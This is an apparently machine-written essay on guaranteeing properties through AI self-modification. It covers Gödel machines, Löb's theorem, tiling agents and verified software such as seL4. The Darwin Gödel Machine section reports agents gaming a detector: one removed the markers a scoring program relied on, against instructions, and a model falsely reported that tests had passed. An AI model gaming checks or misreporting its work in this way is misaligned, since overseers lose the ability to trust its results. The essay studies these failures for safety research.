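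The example is extreme, since most designers would raise the time limit if their original program scored zero, but the same trade could easily happen on a smaller scale. Suppose the wholesaler's test gives the planner one minute per district. A rewrite that skips the search for road closures will finish more districts in time but send some vans down closed roads that the slower planner would have avoided.

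Running the programs with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The paper suggests keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the test with a longer one. It does not determine how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Accepting only proved changes

A proof can cover behaviour that would take too long to observe in a test. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how the original Gödel machine uses proofs to decide when to rewrite its own software.

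The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its proofs begin from a set of axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what is known about the environment, which events bring rewards or penalties, and the utility function. The axioms also describe the initial software, including the axioms themselves. They can do this without circularity because a program can contain instructions that print its own code.

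A rewrite then goes through these steps:

1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. They can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording a fact read from the machine's memory, so they can't insert a false step.
2. When a proof is ready, the machine checks whether its last line has one particular form. It must state that switching to the proposed rewrite at a given time has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
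3. If that time hasn't passed, the machine waits for it and hands control to the rewrite.
4. The rewrite can replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, assuming the axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

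Some useful rewrites have easy proofs, because the machine only has to show which option is better, without calculating the value of either. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

The machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to its current one. This rule combines proof with the realistic agent's way of judging the future. The machine wouldn't adopt a function that always returns 1, because it couldn't prove that doing so would bring more of what it values now. But it might adopt a new goal in one of Omohundro's exceptional cases, if it could prove that doing so would serve the old one. The text of the goal is therefore not necessarily invariant.

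A rule that requires higher expected utility also permits gambles. A rewrite that usually saves fuel but occasionally causes disaster could pass if the average gain is large enough. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, including ones that measure the worst case, which would suit a designer who mainly wants to avoid losing the goal.

The initial search is extremely slow because it divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives less to longer ones. If there are ten possible instructions, a particular program of twenty instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps per second, a program that needs only 1,000 steps could take about three million years to complete. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the slowdown factor doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, and he hopes that the machine will soon improve its own searcher. A designer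 could also start with a much better searcher without making acceptance less reliable, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the machine found it.

### From one proof to every successor

A sound acceptance rule can protect a property through any number of changes. Let *P* be the property the designer wants to keep, such as the £500 spending limit. As with the counter that could replace its own instruction, the induction needs something stronger than *P*. Call a version of the system *safe* if it has *P* and adopts a successor only when the acceptance rule approves. The argument needs two assumptions:

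- The first version is safe.
- The rule approves a successor only if that successor is safe.

Suppose version *n* is safe. It adopts version *n* + 1 only if the rule approves, and the rule approves only safe successors, so version *n* + 1 is safe too. Since the first version is safe, every later version is safe and has *P*. This holds whether the changes came from a careful search, a language model or an attacker.

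If the rule checked only for *P*, a successor could stay within the spending limit but stop consulting the rule, and then adopt a planner that spends £5,000. Proof is one way to satisfy the second assumption. If the axioms are true and the checker accepts only valid proofs, any statement whose proof it accepts, such as "this successor is safe", will be true.

The Gödel machine doesn't have to keep its acceptance rule. It may rewrite its proof searcher, or even delete it if proofs have stopped being useful. Instead of relying on a permanent rule, it requires each proof to account for everything the new software will do, including any changes it makes later. Schmidhuber argues that the first proof therefore already accounts for any later change that might be destructive. This argument holds if the machine can find such a proof, but that is a lot to prove about a successor that will make its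 own decisions by proof.

### The improvements that proof misses

A proof rule accepts a change only when there is a proof that the change is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that, for the same simple score as before, any sound rule of this kind will miss infinitely many real improvements.

A computer could list every change the rule would accept by checking all possible proofs in order. But no computer could list all the real improvements and nothing else, because confirming that a candidate is better requires knowing that the current program scores 0, and if that program never stops, running it will never show this. Since the rule is sound, every change it accepts is a real improvement, so it must miss some real improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the computer's list would make the list complete.

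For example, suppose the current program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs 1 if it finds one, while the candidate outputs 1 immediately. The candidate is an improvement only if the conjecture is true, so the rule can't accept it without a proof of the conjecture. Schmidhuber also describes a version of the Gödel machine that accepts any change it can prove will not make things worse. That version could accept this candidate at once, because nothing scores higher than 1, but it would still miss infinitely many other harmless changes.

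Missing infinitely many improvements may matter less than it seems, because the rule can also accept infinitely many. The wholesaler cares whether it misses the valuable ones. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by the limitation, arguing that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, humans can't do much about it either. This seems wrong in practice, since people often adopt unproved improvements because they worked well in a trial.

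### Replacing proofs with benchmarks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a self-modifying system that relies on trials in this way. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), they argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Faster proof search wouldn't solve this, because nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will respond to a tool.

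The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and some code that the agent can edit. At first the agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.

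The system relies on benchmarks, but it keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower. The series of changes that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, included two that lowered the score. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have rejected both. Keeping weaker agents seems reasonable when the aim is to discover better designs in a sandbox, but in the wholesaler's live program it would mean accepting late deliveries in the hope of a better planner later.

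After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the changes or when the system kept only its latest working version. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although that run had never used Polyglot. Its code also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, the success rate on SWE-bench rose from 19% with the original code to 59.5% with the improved code. These results are good evidence that the agents had become better programmers and hadn't just adapted to one test.

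In another experiment that went wrong, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its language model from pretending to use tools. The model sometimes made up both a command and its result, and in one case it reported that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The agents' code recorded special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and a scoring program checked the model's ordinary text for copies of those markers, which it counted as signs of faked tool use.

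One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately, partly by removing invented tool results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The problem remained unsolved, but the scoring program had no markers to detect.

Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from the agents during self-modification and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. This fits the theoretical point that secrecy makes a rule harder to defeat but doesn't make it sound. A proof requirement might not have stopped the cheating agent either. Removing the markers did produce a perfect score, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have proved the change useful.

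The researchers ran everything in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the changes and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. They also kept the procedure for choosing and archiving agents outside the system's control. Later systems still use measured performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive a whole family of related agents is. The measure is meant to approximate the way the Gödel machine accounts for long-term consequences, but it is an estimate and does not prove anything about the next change.

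### What each rule guarantees

The guarantees differ in what they protect as well as in how strong they are.

| Acceptance rule | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the present goal, with perfect optimisation | Every successor acts as well as possible by the first goal | The agent values the future realistically and knows what each change does |
| Judge by the present goal, with nearly perfect optimisation | The expected loss is small as seen from the first step, but may become total later | The agent discounts the future, and nobody corrects it |
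| Adopt a higher score on a time-limited test | Each accepted change raises that test score | The score is exact, and no change can interfere with the test |
| Adopt only changes with a checked proof | Every successor has the proved property | The axioms are true, the checker is correct, and every successor keeps the rule |

A designer can combine these rules. The wholesaler could require a proof that a rewrite preserves the spending limit and the acceptance rule, and a better test score as evidence that it improves deliveries. The proof would usually be easy because most rewrites of the planner don't touch the payment component, so the rule would reject few improvements for lack of a proof. The spending limit would hold through any number of rewrites, but punctuality would still depend on how well the test measures it.

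## Changing the part that checks the proofs

Suppose the delivery program proposes to replace its own proof checker with a faster one. If both checkers use the same rules of proof, the program may be able to show that they accept exactly the same proofs, which is an ordinary fact about two pieces of code. Showing that every change the new checker will ever approve is safe is harder, because the program must prove that whatever those rules prove is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits what the program can prove about its own rules.

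### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a consistent proof system, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Suppose also that a computer can check its proofs and that it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □*A* for "*T* proves *A*". Proofs can be coded as whole numbers, so *T* can reason about □*A* as it does about any other statement of arithmetic. The claim that *T* is right about *A* if it proves *A* is then □*A* → *A*. According to Löb's theorem:

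If *T* proves □*A* → *A*, then *T* proves *A*.

*T* can itself prove the formal version of this, □(□*A* → *A*) → □*A*. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are correct only if it can already prove that statement. If *A* is "0 = 1", then □*A* → *A* means that *T* is consistent. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

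The proof is short:

1. Assume that *T* proves □*A* → *A*.
2. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, write a sentence *L* that says "if *T* proves *L*, then *A*".
3. If *T* proves *L*, then it proves □*L* → *A*. It can also prove □*L*, by checking its proof of *L*, and so it proves *A*. *T* can carry out this argument itself, which means that it proves □*L* → □*A*.
4. Combining this with the first step, *T* proves □*L* → *A*.
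5. That is exactly what *L* says, so *T* proves *L*.
6. By checking this proof, *T* also proves □*L*, and with step 4 it proves *A*.

None of this makes *T* unreliable. Everything it proves may be true, and a person may have excellent reasons to think so.

### A successor that acts on its own proofs

In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification. They wanted to describe agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano.

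The difficulty arises as follows:

1. An agent takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. The successor may be much faster, so the agent can't predict which actions it will take or which proofs it will find.
3. Building the successor is itself an action, so *T* must prove that it is safe.
4. The agent can prove that if the successor takes an action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe".
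5. It needs to conclude that *b* really is safe. For this it needs □(*b* is safe) → (*b* is safe), for every action *b* the successor might take.
6. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. If *T* could prove it for an action known to be unsafe, it would contradict itself.

The agent therefore can't approve its own design on these grounds. It has the same problem even if it builds no new machine, because leaving later decisions to itself means relying on proofs it hasn't found yet. The Gödel machine seems to face this problem whenever the value of a rewrite depends on what it later proves.

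The obstacle concerns only proofs that the agent hasn't seen. If the successor hands over a finished proof, the agent can check it line by line. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within *T*. When the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine still can't act on the report until it has checked the whole proof, even though it knows the proof will pass.

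One could allow the machine to act on "*T* proves *A*" whenever it may act on *A*. This handles the assistant's report but not every similar case. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *T* proves *A*" without being able to tell which. Or it might prove that *T* can establish a statement for each whole number, without being able to prove that the statement holds for all of them. "This number does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is such a statement. If a given number doesn't code such a proof, a finite check will confirm that. If it does, *T* is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. *T* can therefore prove that it proves the statement for each number, but it can't prove that no number codes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency.

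### Trusting only weaker systems

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be a system whose axioms are true. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with added axioms saying that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same about *T*₁, and so on. All these systems are sound, and each can be used to show that whatever a lower one proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₅ can therefore approve a successor that uses *T*₄, which can approve one that uses *T*₃. After five replacements, the current version uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor in this way.

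*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes the problem as a restriction that lets an agent trust only agents with strictly weaker reasoning systems. Starting with a system that contains all the numbered ones doesn't remove the restriction. The agent can approve a successor at any numbered level, but it has to pick one, and each later successor must use a lower level until none remain.

A countdown may be acceptable if the designer knows roughly how many changes to expect. A delivery program that replaces its checker every night would use up a thousand levels in less than three years and a million in about 2,700 years. A system that replaced its checker a thousand times a second would use up a million levels in 17 minutes. *T*₀ can also be strong enough for every proof about spending limits that the wholesaler will ever want. But the system cannot keep improving forever under this plan, and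 each new version can approve less than the one before, even if it plans routes much better.

### Keeping the checker fixed

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to prevent the system from changing its checker. Weaver suggests reducing the second agent to a theorem-proving assistant that may think but not act. For a self-modifying system, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. In the delivery program, the planner could propose changes and supply proofs, while a separate component that the planner can't alter checks each proof and installs the change if the proof is valid.

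If the checker stays fixed, it only judges finished proofs, so nobody needs to prove within *T* that all of *T*'s proofs are true. Anyone who trusts all of those proofs does need to believe it, but Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that. The main drawback is that a fixed checker can never adopt stronger axioms. If a useful rewrite is provable only with an axiom that *T* lacks, the system will never accept it.

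The program can still improve its checker in some ways if the designer chooses the invariant carefully. Suppose the invariant requires only that every accepted change has a valid proof in *T*. The program can then switch to a faster checker if it proves that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject. It doesn't have to prove that the accepted changes are safe, because the people who trust *T* draw that conclusion themselves.

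### Endless sequences of agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for agents that could keep approving successors forever. Their draft presents two infinite sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next and no agent's reasoning power falls below a fixed level. Weaver calls both constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor" that is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem fundamentally.

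Weaver's own construction is similar. It adds to the proof system the notion of a statement being assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. If *A* holds, the system may infer that *A* is assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring *A* from "*A* is assertible". It also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible, which is as close as it comes to proving that they are true.

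This is enough for the assistant, provided the machine may act on "*A* is assertible" whenever it may act on *A*. Weaver proves that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are true, the system will never prove that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone isn't enough, because adding the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent gives a consistent system in which 0 = 1 is provably assertible, and a machine could then act on 0 = 1.

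For a successor that acts by itself, Weaver assigns each agent a number. The first agent may act if it can prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible to degree κ₁, which means that "it is assertible that" is repeated κ₁ times before the statement. The second agent's degree is κ₂, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent knows that the second will act only with a proof of degree κ₂. Since provable statements are assertible, the first agent can conclude that "the goal is achieved" will be assertible to degree κ₂ + 1, which is the degree it needs. All the agents use the same proof system.

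An endless line of agents needs an endless list of such equations, starting with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1 and κ₂ = κ₃ + 1. No ordinary whole numbers satisfy them all, because a whole number can't be reduced by one forever without going below zero. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and these always have a solution. For example, the first thousand hold if κ₁ is 1,000, κ₂ is 999 and so on down to zero. The equations therefore never lead to a contradiction, although they describe numbers larger than any in ordinary arithmetic.

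Weaver intuitively thinks of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. That seems a reasonable guide to how the proofs work, but it leaves unclear what a wholesaler should expect from a van whose punctuality is assertible to such a degree. A designer who needed only a million generations could avoid the strange numbers by setting κ₁ to a million. The agents' reasoning power would stay the same, but the degrees would decrease with each generation instead.

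### Logics without Löb's theorem

Another approach is to give up one of the rules that the proof of Löb's theorem uses. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies it to logics of knowledge and belief, where □*A* means that an agent knows or believes *A*. Löb's theorem holds in such a logic under four conditions:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves.
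- If it believes *A* and believes that *A* implies *B*, it believes *B*.
- It believes everything the logic proves.
- If it believes *A*, it believes that it believes *A*.

Ahrenbach shows that several standard logics meet all four conditions for agents that can reason about themselves, and that this leads to contradictions. The proposed logics drop the last condition, which philosophers call positive introspection. An agent's beliefs must still be consistent, and it may believe a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim.

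This may describe people reasonably well, since they are often unsure what they believe, but it is harder to apply to a machine that works by proof. Positive introspection corresponds to the step in which *T* checks a proof and so proves that the proof exists. A program with a finished proof in its memory can always do this.

Giving up positive introspection also doesn't seem to be enough. Ahrenbach's logics keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that it knows whatever the logic proves. These rules lead to a contradiction when applied to the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. The logic therefore proves that the agent doesn't know the sentence, which is what the sentence says. But the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it does know the sentence. Philosophers call this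 the paradox of the knower, and no step in it uses positive introspection.

The rules for belief avoid this paradox because they don't require beliefs to be true. But if we also assume that the agent believes, in general, that its beliefs are true, a similar argument leads to another contradiction. An agent that reasons in these logics therefore still can't approve its successor on the grounds that whatever the successor believes will be true.

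### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) changes what the agent has to prove and keeps ordinary logic. A program must answer either whether it would like chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every program in every chain of accepted successors to take the chocolate. In the wholesaler's case, taking the chocolate could stand for staying within the £500 limit.

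In the first attempt, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors it starts. The program accepts a successor if *T* proves that the successor is good. If *T* is sound, every program in any resulting chain takes the chocolate. But the program can't accept a copy of itself. To prove that the copy is good, *T* would have to prove that every program it proves good is good. This would have to hold even for programs that refuse the chocolate, and by Löb's theorem *T* would then prove that those programs are good, which is false.

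Payor changes the definition of "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor, *T* proves that the successor is good in this same sense. The revised program accepts exactly those successors that *T* proves good. For the program to accept a copy of itself, *T* has to show that whenever *T* proves a successor good, *T* proves that successor good. This is trivially true, so the program accepts its copy.

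The designer can still conclude by induction over the accepted changes that every program in the chain takes the chocolate. At each step, the designer relies on *T* being sound to go from "*T* proves that the successor is good" to "the successor is good". The program itself never proves that *T* is sound.

The revised program accepts the first version and every successor that the first version would have accepted. It is still fairly rigid. For example, it rejects a program that accepts successors when given a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because *T* can't generally go from "*T* proves that *T* proves *A*" to "*T* proves *A*". Payor describes the method as brittle because it works by adding one layer of proof just before the next search for a proof. He would like the same behaviour to follow from a better theory. Payor credits somebody called Giles with suggesting the idea 13 years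 earlier.

One commenter suspected that the circular definition of "good" might have many solutions, so that programs using different ones would reject each other. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions are provably equivalent.

### Is the obstacle real?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there was never an obstacle, because any agent that acts on its reasoning must already believe that the reasoning is sound. People, for example, rely on formal reasoning every day without proving that it is sound. The belief in soundness is about how the logic's symbols relate to the world, so it lies outside the logic. An agent that has this belief can extend it to proofs from any source.

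Abram Demski, who works on tiling, replied that this only moves the problem. Call the original logic *L*. An agent that uses *L* and also believes *L* is sound is in effect using a stronger system, *L*′. The agent can trust agents that use only *L*, but not agents that share its belief about *L*, so it can't trust itself. Demski also asked what the agent would do differently. The answer was that the agent's reasoning wouldn't change. If so, the 2013 proofs still apply to it.

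The post's author answered that the second agent's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in *L*. That is true of a theorem-proving assistant and of the planner that submits proofs to a fixed checker, but not of a successor that will act on its own judgment and choose its own successors, the case that concerned Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The author is right that Löb's theorem gives the wholesaler no reason to distrust *T*. But a machine that acts only on what it can prove can't use the wholesaler's confidence unless somebody changes its rule for acting.

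### Comparing expected values

People will usually leave a decision to their future selves without proof, as long as they expect the later decision to be at least as good as one they could make now. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents tile. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch proofs that some of them do.

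Their agents choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. They follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. Many agents that don't follow this theory want to modify themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse once it sees heads, so before the toss it would prefer to modify itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it gains nothing from the modification.

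In the simplest version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that includes self-modification if the environment is fair, meaning that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how it works inside. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for results in which an agent can't predict what its successor will do.

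The other version considers one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. Pressing green twice earns $10, pressing red twice earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability *r*, then pressing red is worth 5*r* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*) dollars, so it will press red whenever *r* is above two-thirds. Such an agent would gain from a modification that made it press green both times, so any proof that it doesn't want to modify itself must exclude situations like this.

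The main theorem depends on five assumptions. Suppose that tonight the delivery program can either leave the choice of tomorrow's route until tomorrow or install a rule that sets the route if it snows.

| Assumption | Meaning for the delivery program |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite fixes the response to exactly one other situation, such as snow, and that response isn't another rewrite |
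| Fine-grained fairness | Installing the snow rule is worth exactly as much as pretending to install it and then taking the same route in snow anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The program doesn't know which route its calculation of the best combination will pick for snow, but expects that route to do at least as well as the best combination would |
| Action coordination | The route that looks best in snow by itself is also part of the best combination |
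| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The program is certain that it will choose tomorrow's route by its present method |

The proof shows that leaving the decision until tomorrow is worth at least as much as installing the rule. By fairness, installing the rule is worth the same as some unmodified action tonight combined with some route in snow, so it can't be worth more than the best such combination. By faith in joint argmax, the program expects to do at least as well as that best combination if its calculation picks the snow route. By action coordination, this is the route it would pick by considering snow alone, and by knowledge of its procedure, it is the route it will pick. The program never has to predict the route or prove that its future reasoning is always right.

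### What the agent has to know

Faith in joint argmax is a very strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations, which raises problems of self-reference. The theorem in effect describes a logically omniscient agent, one that already knows every consequence of what it knows. No computer is like this, and a program that rewrites itself to plan better usually does so because its ability to work things out is limited.

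Demski and colleagues hope to replace this agent with one based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These probabilities improve with time, but the early ones can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for an updateless agent, because it bases its decisions on its early beliefs. The paper contains conjectures about how to solve this problem, but no theorem.

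*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) tries to do without omniscience by letting the agent learn from repeated decisions. It first allows the faith assumption to be wrong by up to ε and shows that the agent then prefers a self-modification by at most ε. This error does not grow through the rest of the proof, and errors in the other assumptions add to it. The paper then proves that, under further conditions, the average of these errors over the rounds so far tends to zero.

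An average can tend to zero while large errors keep occurring. Suppose the agent strongly prefers a harmful modification only in rounds whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). Over a billion rounds this happens about 31,600 times, but in only 0.003% of rounds, and the share continues to fall. Errors this rare may be acceptable when choosing routes, but a single irreversible modification could make the agent lose a goal. The result also gives no bound on how many rounds it takes for the average to become small.

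The further conditions are demanding too. In one version of the result, the agent's response in one situation must carry no information about its response in another. A second version replaces this with a condition that the agent can check, but the agent may then settle on a way of acting that isn't the best available. In the third version, the agent must try every combination of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It can skip irreversible self-modifications, because the fairness assumption lets it learn their value by pretending to modify itself and then acting as the modified version would. But it must try everything else, and the proof assumes that each combination has the same average reward every time, whereas a wholesaler that experiments with withholding insulin can't expect to start the next round in the same position.

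### Indifference to change

All of Demski and colleagues' theorems show only that the agent does not *strictly prefer* to modify itself. It may still do so, because it may consider a modification exactly as good as leaving itself alone. For example, a program that is certain it will never overspend expects that deleting its own spending check would make no difference, so it is indifferent to the deletion. If it settles ties by tossing a coin and faces ten such choices, it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping the check every time.

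A designer could add a rule that the agent must leave itself unchanged in a tie. The agent would then leave that rule alone too, as long as its estimates are exact. But an agent that makes small errors will rarely see an exact tie. If it overestimates the value of deleting the check by even a thousandth of a penny, it prefers to delete it, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply. Requiring a modification to be better by some margin would handle errors smaller than the margin, but the agent would also reject some small improvements.

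The agent's indifference also depends on its own beliefs, and the check may matter because those beliefs could be wrong. The wholesaler wants a spending check for cases where the program is certain that it won't overspend but is mistaken.

### From idealised agents to built systems

For idealised agents, these results rule out one form of self-trust and show that weaker forms can be enough. An agent can't prove within its own system that the system is always right, but it can approve a copy of itself if it only has to prove that each later change will come with a proof. An agent that compares expected values can leave decisions to its future self if it meets Demski and colleagues' assumptions. What the agents preserve may still be harmful, because Payor's argument works equally well if "takes the chocolate" is replaced with "spends the whole fund on the first day".

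Current AI systems don't closely resemble either kind of agent. A language-model agent acts without waiting for a proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from adopting a successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps new agents without any proof that their later judgments will be sound. The tiling theorems give no assurance about such successors, because nobody has shown that language-model agents maximise the expected value of a fixed utility function.

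In Demski and colleagues' main theorem, each modification fixes the response to one situation, whereas a single training update to a neural network can slightly change its response to almost every input. They think it should be possible to relax this limit considerably, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent modification. They also say that tiling theorems are still far from providing significant practical guidance.

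## Finding what a proof leaves uncovered

Even the short proof about the payment component depends on conditions it doesn't establish. It shows that ten lines of code keep spending within £500, provided the planner can't alter those lines or their stored numbers, there is no other route to the bank, and the computer runs the code correctly.

In computer science, a system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must work for a guarantee to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into formal models of parts of the system, parts that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. Someone judging a design also has to ask whether the specification matches what its owner meant.

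| Assumption | For the payment component | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The specification says what the owner meant | "Spending" covers all money that leaves the fund | The bank deducts its fees separately |
| The model matches the real system | The component handles one request at a time | Two processor cores run it at once |
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | "Verified" means that the tool completed a proof | The tool crashes, and another program reads the crash as success |
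| The hardware obeys its description | The stored balance stays as written | A flipped bit raises it |

Verified software has been in use long enough to show which of these assumptions tend to fail.

### The seL4 kernel

The operating system's kernel, which has full control of the hardware and separates programs from one another, normally keeps the planner out of the payment component's memory. A kernel bug could let the planner change the balance even if all ten lines were perfect. seL4 is a very small kernel designed to make a proof feasible. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification, which they believed was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

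According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines per line of code, and the collection of proofs has since grown to well over a million lines. Later proofs showed that the specification itself has useful properties, such as preventing a program from modifying another's data without authorisation. On some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

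The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. The main items are:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a proper state.
- The code that manages the processor's caches works and has no effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
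- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The Foundation says it knows the last assumption is false, because a program can learn secrets from how long operations take. The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. The Foundation also assumes that the logic it uses is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly, but considers these assumptions much less likely to cause problems than the others.

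Its record supports that ranking. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in configurations that count as verified. The project did this count itself, but it also publishes its serious faults. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug in the 32-bit Arm version. A program with enough authority over memory could unmap a page, request a cache operation on it and crash the whole system. The bug was in every earlier version, including verified configurations. The proof assumed that cache operations were correct, so rechecking it would not have revealed the bug. Two common frameworks for building on seL4 don't give their components enough authority to trigger it.

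The seL4 project is still extending its proofs. In 2026 it completed a correctness proof on RISC-V processors for the version that controls how much processor time each program gets, and a confidentiality proof on 64-bit Arm. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) still lists unverified startup code and abstract cache models among the limitations, and verification for several processor cores is in progress. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the next release, 17.0.0, came partly from an audit of code outside the proofs, and that the AI company Anthropic reported some of the problems. seL4 runs in drones, national security systems and mass-produced electric cars.

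### The CompCert compiler

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C code into processor instructions. Its proof shows that if compilation succeeds and the C program does nothing the language leaves undefined, the compiled program behaves as the C program should. The proof doesn't cover a program that reads past the end of an array, for example.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared CompCert with unverified compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so if the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested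 crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert also had bugs at first. Six bugs that produced wrong code were in its unverified front end, which prepares the C program for the proved part. One made a comparison return 0 instead of 1. Two other bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the limit on a 16-bit instruction field, which can't hold a number below −32,768, and CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the instruction, so the mistake didn't produce a faulty program.

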